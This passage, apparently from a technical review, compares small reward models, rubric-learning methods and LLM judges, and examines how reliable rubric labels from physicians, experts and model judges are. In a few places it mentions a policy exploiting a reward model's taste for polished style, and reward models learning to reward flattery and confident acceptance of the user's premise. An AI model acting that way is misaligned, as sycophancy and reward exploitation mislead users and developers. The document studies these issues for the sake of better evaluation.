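TinyRM, which Pan (2025) describes in *Tiny Reward Models*, works without reference answers. Pan trained ModernBERT models with 150 million and 400 million parameters on public datasets of pairwise preferences. The standard method, a classification layer on top of the encoder, worked poorly. Labeling every token in a response "chosen" or "rejected" didn't work well either.

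A fill-in-the-blank format did much better. The input contains an instruction, such as to choose based on mathematical accuracy, then two responses numbered 0 and 1, and then a sentence saying which is better, with the number left blank. Encoders learn language by predicting hidden words, so this format turns the comparison into a task they were already trained to do. The probabilities the model assigns to 0 and 1 give its preference.

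Pan also froze the lower layers and, in some runs, used DoRA, which separates the model's weights into a magnitude and a direction. DoRA trains the magnitude directly and adjusts the direction through a small correction, so far fewer numbers need training. It helped most on reasoning. Pan didn't test these choices one at a time, so their individual contributions are unclear.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, with its two chat categories merged.

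| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three TinyRM specialists | 400 million each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One TinyRM for all three domains | 400 million | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Three TinyRM specialists | 150 million each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | undisclosed | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

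Three separate models, each trained for one domain, together scored 86.4 overall, equal to a leading commercial model of 2024. A single 400-million-parameter model trained on all the domains scored 75.6, below even the 150-million-parameter specialists. Averaging the specialists' weights into one model didn't produce a good generalist either. At this size, accuracy fell more when one model covered more kinds of prompt than when the parameters were cut by more than half.

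Conversation was the weakest domain. Pan suggests that large language models have an advantage there because their developers trained them on conversations, and that good public preference data for chat is scarce. One pass over a conversation dataset before preference training raised the chat score from 78.8 to 83.9, which fits the first explanation.

Pan acknowledges that the comparison isn't like-for-like, because TinyRM sees both responses at once, whereas official RewardBench scoring rates each separately. This difference also affects how much compute it takes to train a policy. If the policy writes 16 responses to a prompt, scoring each one individually takes 16 passes, while comparing every pair takes 120. Comparing one response with each of the others would take only 15 passes but would probably give a noisier ranking.

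### Does a better output layer make up for size?

A reward model usually computes its score from the internal state at the last token. That state may reflect a wrong final answer well but not a flaw in the middle of the response. Averaging the states of all tokens captures qualities spread through the text, such as coherence, but can dilute the signal from a single serious error.

Miao, Liang and Du (2026), in *AdaJudge*, combined the two. AdaJudge adds two or three small transformer blocks to the backbone and then summarizes the states in three ways: the last token, the plain average, and a weighted average with learned weights. Each summary gets its own score, and a small network sets the weights π for the final reward from the three summaries and the prompt:

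r = π(last) s(last) + π(mean) s(mean) + π(attention) s(attention)

The team trained all versions on about 40,500 human pairwise preferences from HelpSteer3. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, then on JudgeBench.

| Backbone | Last token | Average | AdaJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 58.0 / 55.1 | 54.7 / 55.7 | 59.8 / 59.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.6 / 62.3 | 69.4 / 64.0 | 70.8 / 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3 / 63.1 | 67.3 / 63.4 | 71.1 / 66.0 |

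AdaJudge gained between 1.4 and 3.8 points over the better of the two fixed methods. Doubling the backbone from 4 to 8 billion parameters made almost no difference. The choice of model family mattered much more. Phi-3.5-mini is about the same size as Qwen3-4B but scored 11 points lower on RM-Bench.

Miao and colleagues stress that the 8-billion-parameter AdaJudge beat a 27-billion-parameter reward model, by 71.1 to 70.5 on RM-Bench and 66.0 to 64.3 on JudgeBench. The larger model is from 2024 and had a different backbone and training data, so these small leads don't show that size is unimportant.

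The average also hides poor accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the worse response has the more polished style. AdaJudge on Qwen3-8B got 43.0% of these right, below the 50% expected from guessing. On Phi-3.5-mini, it scored higher than the last-token version on easy pairs (92.2% against 79.1%) but lower on hard pairs (21.1% against 34.7%). That model apparently learned to rely more on style, which a policy could exploit during training.

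### The case against training a scorer

A developer may not need to train a reward model. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses preference labels to learn a written rubric, which an ordinary judge then applies. The method is called Auto-Rubric and is unrelated to *Autorubric*.

The language model Qwen3-32B starts with one pair of responses and a label marking the better one. It writes a rubric that explains the preference, then uses the rubric to judge the same pair. If the rubric leads to the wrong choice, the model revises it, up to ten times.

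After many pairs, this produces a pile of overlapping rubrics. To thin it out, the method converts each rubric into a vector that represents its meaning and adds rubrics one at a time, always choosing the one that most increases

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

Here the columns of E are the vectors of the selected rubrics, n is their number, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance. The determinant is large when the vectors point in different directions and barely grows when a new rubric repeats an old one. C can fall when the method adds a redundant rubric, because n is in the denominator. After 70 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3, new rubrics had stopped adding anything. About 60 remained, and the method grouped them under five headings, such as factual accuracy and clarity.

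On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% with these rubrics. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model built on the same backbone and trained on 26 million preference pairs, scored 78.20%.

This is a striking result for 70 labelled pairs, but the choice of comparison model makes it look better than it is. A sibling of the Skywork model, built on Llama-3.1-8B, scored 86.50%. The Qwen judge reached 74.37% with no rubric and 78.93% with a prompt that experts had written for another benchmark, so about 70% of the improvement could be had without learning from preferences. The learned rubrics hardly helped a weaker judge, Llama-3.1-8B, which rose only from 43.80% to 45.36%.

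The judge uses far more computation per response than the Skywork model, which reads a response once and outputs a number. The judge's 80.91% came from ten votes, each of which requires it to write out a chain of reasoning before its verdict. If each chain took 500 tokens, an illustrative figure, ten votes would generate 5,000 tokens, while the reward model generates none. Learning the rubric takes little computation and happens only once, but the votes are repeated for every judgment. Xie, Huang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and suggest five to ten votes as a reasonable compromise.

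On RM-Bench, the judge scored 88.3% with only one vote, compared with 82.6% for the Skywork model. It scored 86.9% without a rubric, so most of that lead came from the judge itself. Together with AdaJudge's results, these scores roughly show what the same 8-billion-parameter backbone can do in different roles.

| Use of Qwen3-8B | Preference pairs | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, last token | 40,500 | 67.3 | 63.1 |
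| Reward model, AdaJudge | 40,500 | 71.1 | 66.0 |
| Reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Judge with written reasoning, no rubric | None | 86.9 | 73.1 |
| Judge with written reasoning, learned rubric | 70 | 88.3 | 75.7 |

With 40,500 pairs, the better reward model scored about 16 points below the judge without a rubric on RM-Bench and 7 points below it on JudgeBench. With 26 million pairs, the gap narrowed to 4 points on RM-Bench and disappeared on JudgeBench. The exact gaps are uncertain because the results come from two papers, the judge saw both responses together, and its JudgeBench result used five votes. Even so, the table suggests that giving up written reasoning lowers accuracy a lot and that recovering it takes a very large number of labels.

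How much a small reward model loses against a large judge depends on the subject. Xie, Huang and colleagues report that Qwen3-32B, judging without a rubric, scored 70.4% on RM-Bench's chat pairs, 89.3% on mathematics and 74.9% on code. AdaJudge, a reward model built on Qwen3-8B, scored 66.9%, 68.0% and 61.9%. The judge is four times larger, which accounts for some of the difference, but the gap is only 3.5 points on chat and more than 21 on mathematics. Unlike a reward model that reads the response once, a judge can work through a calculation step by step before deciding. On the hard pairs, the judge scored 77.7% and AdaJudge 43.0%.

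This seems to conflict with TinyRM's results, where reasoning was the strongest domain. TinyRM may have learned to recognize surface differences between correct and incorrect solutions in RewardBench without checking the solutions. RM-Bench deliberately varies style, which makes such clues less useful. Anyone who wants a small reward model for mathematics should therefore test it on pairs with matched style.

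Rubric criteria probably differ in the same way. A model can judge "uses plain language" in one pass, but it may need to work through the calculation to judge "calculates the dose correctly for the patient's weight". A developer could use a small reward model for the first kind of criterion and keep a judge for the second.

### Small judges that still write

A small generative judge, which still writes out its reasons, is a compromise between a small reward model and a large judge. In *OpenRubrics* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues trained two models that run in sequence. The first writes a rubric for the prompt, and the second uses it to pick the better of two responses.

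To create training rubrics, the team showed a language model each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. The model wrote "hard rules", such as a limit on the number of paragraphs, and "principles", such as originality. The team then kept a rubric only if the same model could use it to pick the preferred response.

Many of the preferences that Liu and colleagues call human came from models or programs. GPT-4 supplied the scores in UltraFeedback, one of the main datasets. Two existing reward models ranked the responses to medical and scientific questions, and programs checked whether responses to instruction-following prompts met the requirements.

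The table shows average accuracy over ten tests, mostly of conversation and instruction following. None of them tests mathematics or code separately.

| Judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, writing its own rubric | 57.7 |
| OpenRubrics, 4 billion parameters | 68.4 |
| OpenRubrics, 8 billion parameters | 70.1 |
| OpenRubrics, 8 billion parameters, five votes | 73.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with rubrics from GPT-4.1 mini | 71.3 |

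Halving the size from 8 to 4 billion parameters lowered the score by only 1.7 points. The 4-billion-parameter judge came within three points of the two commercial judges, although those were inexpensive models from 2025, not the strongest available.

The 8-billion-parameter version took 131 seconds for 100 comparisons, including the time to write the rubrics. Two 14-billion-parameter reasoning judges took 323 and 382 seconds. A developer can save more time by storing the rubric for each prompt and reusing it for every response. But the judge, like TinyRM, compares responses in pairs, so ranking many responses to a prompt takes a lot of computation. RUBRIC-ARROW, whose two 8-billion-parameter models also write and apply rubrics, avoids this by scoring each response separately.

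The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes an agent that searches the web and writes long research reports, and a judge that marks those reports on one criterion at a time. Marking one report against its whole rubric with a large model would have taken dozens of calls, which was too slow and expensive for training. StepFun instead had a strong model mark combinations of query, rubric and report and explain its marks. It then trained the judge to imitate those marks and explanations, and used reinforcement learning to make the judge's output format more consistent and its scoring more robust. Language models also wrote the rubrics, so no criteria or marks came from people.

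The marks were originally "fully satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", worth 1, 0.5 and 0. StepFun found that strong models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, about the middle category. It therefore removed that category and now counts partial satisfaction against the report. Partial satisfaction earns 0 on a desirable criterion and 1 on an undesirable one, which has a negative weight, so the report takes the full penalty.

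Suppose a report partly satisfies "identifies the main legal risks" (weight 4) and "makes claims without evidence" (weight −3). The original mapping gives 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the strict mapping gives 0 − 3 = −3. The strict mapping removes an unreliable distinction from the reward, but it also gives the policy no credit for going from no risk analysis to a partial one.

StepFun describes the judge without giving its size, its agreement with the strong model or its cost per report. The policy trained with it scored 61.42 on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark with expert-written criteria. StepFun considers this score comparable to those of OpenAI's and Google's research agents. The result shows that the approach is practical, but the policy also went through two earlier training stages, so its score doesn't measure how much accuracy the judge lost in distillation.

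StepFun also observes, without giving data, that rubric quality often matters more than judge strength for agreement with human experts. The Auto-Rubric results partly support this. Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2 with learned rubrics, while Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger, scored 75.6% without them. But Llama-3.1-8B scored only 45.4% with the same rubrics. A good rubric can apparently make up for some of the difference in size, provided the judge is able to apply it. These are also preference tests, and the results could differ for agreement with experts on single criteria.

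### From a reward model back to a rubric

A readable rubric can also help developers find out what a reward model has learned. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenAI's method for this, ARGO, which trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write rubrics. A fixed judge compares pairs of responses using each rubric, and the reward is higher when the judge's preferences match the reward model's more closely.

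The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities measures the mismatch. If the reward model and the judge both give response A a 90% chance of being the better one, the divergence is 0. If the reward model stays at 90%, the divergence rises to 0.37 when the judge gives A 50% and to 1.76 when the judge gives A 10%. The divergence therefore penalizes the rubric only slightly for disagreement on close calls, and heavily for contradicting the reward model where it is confident.

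OpenAI applied ARGO to two reward models trained on pairwise preferences, one from people who resembled ordinary ChatGPT users and the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The rubric for the users' model rewarded concrete output, such as code or lists, even if it contained minor inaccuracies, and responses that confidently accepted the user's premise. The rubric for the experts' model emphasized accuracy, following instructions and short refusals. Some of the contrast may come from the prompts and responses, which also differed between the groups.

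A third reward model was trained on people's comparisons of how web pages looked. It ranked a page with a stronger layout higher even though some of the buttons were broken, and the rubric ARGO recovered likewise placed visual design above working functions.

On the users' preferences, rubrics trained to match the reward model were about 76% accurate on new pairs, against about 64% for rubrics trained directly on the users' labels. Sodhi and colleagues think this is because the reward model smooths out noise in the labels. But elsewhere they define accuracy as agreement with the reward model. If they did so here too, the test favoured the rubrics trained to match it.

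An agreement of 76% is about halfway between chance (50%) and perfect agreement, so the rubric leaves much of the reward model's behaviour unexplained. Some of the disagreement may come from near-ties or inconsistency in the judge, and some probably comes from preferences that depend on the kind of prompt. ARGO learns one rubric for a whole domain, which Sodhi and colleagues consider too coarse when a sales report and a legal document need different things.

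A reward model trained on rubric labels can't give reasons for its marks, even if it predicts one for each criterion. Training it this way doesn't remove mistakes in the labels, and neither does writing a rubric to describe the trained model. If the labellers rewarded flattery, the reward model can learn to do so too, and an accurate rubric for that model would then list flattery as a strength.

At least a developer can see such a criterion in a rubric and delete it. Sodhi and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows how reliably such edits improve the policy trained afterwards. A safer use might be to recover a rubric from a small reward model and compare it with the one behind its training labels. If the original criterion is "states the correct dose" and the recovered one is "sounds confident about the dose", the developer can test whether the model rewards confident answers that give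 the wrong dose.

### Choosing between a scorer and a judge

The first consideration is the number of judgments needed, because a small reward model is worth training mainly for long or repeated runs. The model should preferably score responses one at a time, since comparing them in pairs loses much of the saving over a large judge.

A developer who is still revising the rubric is better off with a judge, since changing a criterion only means changing the prompt. A reward model may need new labels and retraining. It makes sense to start with a judge and, once the rubric has settled, train the smaller model on the judge's labels or on people's.

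A generative judge is more useful when someone has to review individual decisions, as in medicine or law, because it can write an explanation. The explanation can be wrong, or may not be what determined the verdict, but a reviewer can check it against the response. If explanations are needed only for monitoring, the reward model can score every response while a judge explains a random sample.

A specialized reward model with 400 million parameters may be enough for a narrow range of prompts, and 150 million may be enough if every prompt has a reference answer. A reward model for a general assistant needs a stronger backbone, and the results for Qwen3 suggest trying 4 billion parameters before 8 billion. If many criteria involve calculations or code, even an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on tens of thousands of labels is likely to miss errors that a judge of the same size would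 catch.

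## How reliable are rubric labels made by people?

Experts agree closely on whether a response states a particular fact, but much less on criteria that are vague or a matter of taste. People without the relevant expertise often label responses differently from experts. In the datasets below, scores on common measures of agreement range from about 0.3 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of that range comes from how the projects cleaned their labels before measuring agreement.

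### From instructions to a final label

Labelling projects give people written guidelines, and many add training and a test. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind did this for Sparrow, an early chatbot trained to follow rules. Each labeller completed 5 to 10 practice tasks and saw an expert's answer after each one. DeepMind also tested labellers on items with a clear correct answer and used data only from people who got at least 75% right.

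Projects that need expert labelers screen them more strictly. In *Xpertbench* (2026), a senior specialist reviews each expert's trial work, and the project excludes people whose quality is inconsistent. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used 38 people with professional experience in physics, chemistry, finance or consulting. Each task took 10 to 20 hours. The same person wrote a question and 15 to 60 criteria for it, and marked three responses "yes" or "no" on every criterion with a brief justification.

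Many projects collect several marks per item because anyone can make mistakes. They can average the marks, take a majority vote, or have another person settle disagreements, which is called adjudication. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used adjudication to test its markers. Three senior physicians independently marked every criterion. The project then compared each physician's marks with those of the other two, and a fourth physician settled any disagreement between those two.

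### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items that two labellers mark the same way. It can look high when nearly every response passes, because two people who pass almost everything will usually agree whether or not they read the responses. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each labeller kept the same pass rate but gave out marks at random.

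Suppose two people mark 100 answers about ibuprofen on two criteria.

| | Warns people with ulcers | Uses plain language |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the answer | 40 | 80 |
| Both fail it | 40 | 0 |
| Only the first labeller passes it | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second labeller passes it | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |
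| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

The two labellers agree on 80% of the answers for plain language, but each passes 90% of them, so chance alone would produce 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% agreement. They never agree on a failure, so a reward model trained on these marks would have no reliable examples of unclear writing to learn from.

HealthBench and later medical benchmarks such as *ClinConsensus* (2026) and *LiveMedBench* (2026) report macro-F1 for a similar reason. The F1 score for passes is twice the number of joint passes, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the number of disagreements. The F1 score for failures is calculated the same way from joint failures, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. For plain language, the F1 scores are 0.89 for passes and 0 for failures. Two labellers with equal pass rates who mark at random get a macro-F1 of 0.5, so a value of 0.7 is only 0.2 above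 chance.

Quadratic-weighted kappa is usually the right measure of agreement for graded marks. It weights a disagreement by the square of its size, so a 0 against a 4 counts 16 times as much as a 0 against a 1. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can measure agreement among more than two labellers. All these scores are hard to compare between datasets with different pass rates, and they become unstable when only a few responses fail.

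### Graded marks in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3

For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 people in the United States rated responses on five attributes, each from 0 to 4. At least three people rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it. The table gives the weighted kappa at three stages of the project.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
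|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First collection | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After improvements | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

The improvements included clearer guidelines for difficult cases, at least two human reviews of every annotation, and the removal of annotators who often disagreed with others. The project kept only the three ratings that agreed most for each sample, then dropped samples whose helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points. It discarded about half of the annotations overall.

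Some of the increase therefore comes from discarding ratings that disagree. Suppose three people rate a response 1, 4 and 4, and two more then rate it 0 and 3. The project keeps 3, 4 and 4, which agree well, and drops the ratings from the two people who found the response unhelpful. This improves the data if those two were careless, but loses information if they had noticed a real fault. The final 0.791 measures agreement only among the labels that were kept, so it is weak evidence of how well two typical labellers agree.

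*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports an even higher weighted kappa, 0.890, from more than 6,400 people. It applied the same kind of filter, but its labels grade the strength of pairwise preferences instead of scoring responses on criteria. Two vendors supplied the labellers. One vendor's labellers mostly gave strong preferences, while the other's, who worked on the multilingual prompts, gave more slight ones. The team suggests that the vendors may have trained people differently or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If training was the cause, the label "better" doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two parts of the dataset.

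### Yes/no marks from physicians and other professionals

HealthBench's test of its own marking is the largest public set of physicians' marks on rubric criteria considered here. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 marks from 186 physicians on 34 criteria. Each case is one response to one conversation, marked on one criterion, and 94% of cases have exactly two marks. Physicians gave a pass 77.0% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. These rates imply a kappa of about 0.37.

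Three other sets of yes/no marks are useful for comparison. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) had two physicians mark responses against a Japanese version of HealthBench. For ProfBench, two more people with the same expertise re-marked 1,127 response-criterion pairs. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had non-experts re-mark 367 of ProfBench's criteria and compared their marks with the experts'.

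| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, physicians with each other | 77.5% | about 0.37 |
| *JHealthBench-L*, physicians with each other | 75.6% | 0.51 |
| ProfBench, experts with each other | not given | 0.91 |
| ProfBench, non-experts with experts | 64.0% | 0.28 |

The Japanese physicians had slightly lower raw agreement than the HealthBench physicians but a much higher kappa. Their figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, so roughly half of their marks were passes, against more than three quarters in HealthBench. Disagreements on single criteria also affected the total scores, which differed by 0.235 on average between the two Japanese physicians, on a scale where a perfect response scores 1. A reward model trained on one physician's totals would have learned noticeably different targets from a model trained on the other's.

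GPT-4.1, the judge HealthBench uses to mark criteria, reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' marks. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample of 3,000 cases and got 0.707. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the conversation's theme, so the judge matched a physician about as well as another physician would. The graders in *JHealthBench-L* did somewhat worse on a small overlapping set of 52 conversations, scoring 0.667 to 0.674, while physicians scored 0.728 against one another.

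Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the 0.709 mainly to disagreement among physicians, which limits how well any grader can do. But that limit is well above 0.709. If every case had two marks at HealthBench's overall rates, a grader that matched every unanimous pair and failed every disputed response would score about 0.86. A judge that is as reliable as one physician can still be less reliable than a panel.

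### Facts and matters of taste

In HelpSteer2, people agreed far more on correctness (0.793) than on complexity (0.427) or coherence (0.428). This suggests that factual criteria are easier to mark consistently, though the final filter may also have raised agreement on correctness, because it selected for agreement on helpfulness and the two ratings were highly correlated (0.94). Coherence isn't obviously a matter of taste, but nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average rating of 3.6 out of 4, so there was little real variation to agree about.

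*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, although its labels are again pairwise preferences. Three experts from a pool of 16 compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Agreement was 0.503 for law and regulation, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. As expected, the experts agreed more on the more factual topics, but they agreed only moderately even on law. Even on a factual topic, people have to weigh many qualities at once to decide which of two long reports is better.

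The experts were unanimous on 57.8% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest, so a model that always sided with the majority would agree with any given expert about 86% of the time. The paper's practical upper bound for a model trained on their labels, the experts' 71.4% raw agreement, is therefore too low.

People can agree closely when criteria are specific, as in ProfBench, where agreement was 0.91. One ProfBench criterion is that the response states that breaching a certain fund's liquidity policy could hurt the fund's credit rating. Only 3% of ProfBench's criteria concern style. In HealthBench, criteria worded as value judgements produced more disagreement than factual ones, but wording explained only about 1% of the variation.

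The 93.9% agreement in *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for law and finance, is about whether the criteria are valid, not whether answers meet them. Two lawyers can agree that an answer should "explain the main risk" but disagree about whether a particular answer does.

### Sparrow, a reward model for rules

DeepMind's 2022 work on its Sparrow chatbot was an early attempt to train a reward model on people's marks for separate criteria. DeepMind wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Labellers tried to make the chatbot break a given rule, then rated whether it had on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". DeepMind collected 14,576 of these conversations, dropped the "unsure" ratings and reduced the rest to yes or no.

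The reward model was Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, with its lower 64 layers frozen and its top 16 trained. Its input was a conversation, one rule and the question of whether Sparrow had followed that rule, and training raised the probability of the correct "Yes" or "No". *RLBFF* used much the same design three years later. DeepMind then trained Sparrow on the average score across the rules plus a separate score for people's overall preferences. People who tried to make the trained Sparrow break a rule succeeded 8% of the time.

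Glaese and colleagues also tested whether specific rules gave better labels than a general one. Two people re-marked each of 1,078 conversations on the specific harm rules and on the general rule "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful". To make the two comparable, the team merged the specific marks into a single label for whether the chatbot had broken any of those rules. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.53 for the merged label and 0.37 for the general rule. But people still agreed poorly on subtle specific rules, such as the one against microaggressions.

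Specific rules also appeared to make the reward model learn faster. The team trained two models on the same rule-by-rule marks from about 380 conversations. One took the rule as input, while the other had a plain linear output layer and learned only whether any rule had been broken. Given one conversation with a violation and one without, the model with rules rated the first as more likely to contain a violation 85% of the time, against 77% for the other model. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. The rules may not account for the whole gap, because the two models also differed in how they produced their output and the test set had only about 160 conversations.

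### Why people disagree, and when averaging helps

Carelessness, lack of expertise, an ambiguous criterion and real differences in values can all produce the same split vote. Averaging more labels works well against carelessness but can leave the other problems unsolved or make them harder to notice.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a careless label as a coin flip. Suppose that 90% of careful people would prefer answer A to answer B, and that labellers pay attention 80% of the time. A then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82% of the comparisons. Extra labels bring the measured share closer to 82%, not 90%, but A stays ahead. A reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss would still rank A above B, but with a score gap of 1.5 instead of 2.2. Real carelessness is often not random. Someone who passes every response unread, or always picks the longer one, makes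 a systematic error that averaging doesn't remove.

People who lack expertise tend to make the same mistakes. If each labeller has a 70% chance of overlooking a dangerous dose, a majority vote of three overlooks it 78% of the time and a vote of five 84%, so adding labels makes the wrong answer look more certain. A few expert labels are more useful here than many lay ones, as the low agreement between non-experts and experts on ProfBench suggests. The evidence that specialty matters among professionals is weaker. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that HealthBench physicians agreed more within their own specialty, but they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that person had marked.

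Even careful labellers interpret an ambiguous criterion in different ways. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), a team member who had not worked with the communities involved applied their rubrics and took one criterion to forbid any decoration, which was stricter than its designers intended. If half of all labellers read it that way, a lightly decorated object would average 0.5, which matches neither reading. Fixing this requires rewriting the criterion, because collecting more labels would leave the average near 0.5.

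Missing information in the prompt has a similar effect. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was unclear, compared with 13.2% of cases without this uncertainty. They disagreed on only 13.4% of cases where the medical question itself was unsettled. Physicians can apparently agree on how a response should handle an open question if they know what the user was asking. However, these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

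Careful, competent people who understand a criterion can still disagree because one values bluntness and another tact, so neither mark is a mistake. An average of 0.6 shows that they disagreed, while a majority vote hides this by recording a 1. Adding labellers gives a more precise measure of their group's opinion, but the developer may care about a different group. Sparrow's labellers all lived in the United Kingdom, spoke English as a first language and had a university degree. Choosing how to combine marks is also a value judgement. When comparing the two reward models, DeepMind counted a rule as broken if either labeller thought so, which favours caution over the average view.

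Two marks per item aren't enough to separate these causes. Showing people the same item twice would help, because when someone disagrees with their own earlier mark, that points to inattention or a borderline case rather than a difference in values. Nobody did this for HealthBench. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same borderline sample again repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians marking chatbot responses are similarly inconsistent, much of their disagreement is random and would shrink with more marks per case.

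Differences in how strict individual physicians are seem to explain little of the variation in HealthBench marks. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation to differences between physicians and 15.8% to differences between criteria. They describe the remaining 81.8% as specific to the case, but that figure overstates the disagreement between physicians. Their statistical model has no term for the quality of each response, so a bad response that both physicians fail also adds to the 81.8%. The 22.5% disagreement rate implies that disagreement accounts for a little over 60% of the variation.

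### Checking and paying labellers

A company can't see how carefully someone works, so it has to test a sample of that person's labels. The usual check compares them with an expert's. Liu and colleagues argue that this works poorly for preferences, because a careful labeller may simply have different tastes from the expert. They propose checking whether each labeller's own labels are consistent. That should catch people who label at random, but a labeller who is consistently wrong, or who consistently favours longer responses, would pass.

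They then ask how to pay people on the basis of such a check. In their model, the labeller chooses a level of care between 0 and 1, and care takes effort. The company can pay a fixed bonus for passing the check, or pay in proportion to the score. Either way it does worse than it would if it could observe care directly. The shortfall shrinks with the number of checked labels, n:

- Fixed bonus: in proportion to 1 / √(I n log n)
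- Proportional pay: in proportion to 1 / (I n)

The quantity I measures how much one checked label reveals about the person's care. Raising n from 100 to 1,000 cuts the shortfall by a factor of about 4 with the fixed bonus and 10 with proportional pay. No contract shrinks the shortfall at a faster rate than proportional pay.

These results about pay are theorems that rest on assumptions about how labellers weigh money against effort, although the paper also uses real preference data. They give a company reason to try proportional pay but don't show that its labels would improve. An earlier theorem favours the bonus instead when labellers choose among a few fixed levels of effort. The advice therefore depends on whether effort works that way, which is hard to check in practice.

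### Labellers who use language models

A labeller can also save effort by asking a chatbot for the answer. ProfBench barred language models from every stage of its work, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* allowed web searches but not language-model tools. Nobody can tell from a ban how many people comply, and requiring a written justification is weak protection because a chatbot can write that too.

If labellers use chatbots without disclosing it, the "human" labels will partly be language-model labels, with the model's biases. Agreement between labellers, a usual quality check, would also become misleading. Two people who paste the same item into the same chatbot will probably agree, so agreement could rise while the amount of human judgement in the data falls. A project could test for this by including items that popular chatbots are known to mark wrongly and checking whether labellers repeat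 those mistakes more often than people working under supervision do.

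## How reliable are rubric labels made by language-model judges?

A language-model judge can mark every response on every criterion, but its accuracy depends heavily on the criterion. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested twelve judges on criteria that a program can check. The judges gave the correct mark 81% to 91% of the time on simple instructions such as "no commas", and 46% to 97% of the time on whether code would pass a particular test. Judges also make several kinds of systematic error, which collecting more labels doesn't average out.

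### Verdicts, scores and probabilities

The simplest way to get a label is to ask the judge a yes/no question about a criterion and read its written verdict. A graded score, such as 1 to 5, can capture finer differences. A third option, which RUBRIC-ARROW uses, is to read the probability the judge assigns to each possible verdict. This works only if the provider reveals those probabilities, and some don't.

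Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, first asked Llama3-70B-Instruct to rate from 0 to 1 how well a response followed a safety rule. Most of the ratings were 0, 0.5 or 1, which made it hard to tell which rules two responses differed on most. Using the probability of a "Yes" answer instead gave a continuous score, but it fluctuated when the rule was irrelevant to the conversation, because neither "Yes" nor "No" made sense.

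The team therefore added a third answer, "Irrelevant", and used P(Yes) − P(No) as the score. Suppose an animal-welfare rule gets probabilities of 0.04 for "Yes", 0.06 for "No" and 0.90 for "Irrelevant" on a question about cybercrime. Its score is −0.02, close to neutral. A response that clearly breaks a relevant rule might get 0.04, 0.94 and 0.02, for a score of −0.90. With P(Yes) alone, both cases would score 0.04.

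### Five safety rules out of a hundred

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. For each pair of responses, A and B, they wanted the five rules that best separated them, so they picked the rules with the highest values of

|ψᵢ(A) − ψᵢ(B)| + γ · sim(prompt, rule i)

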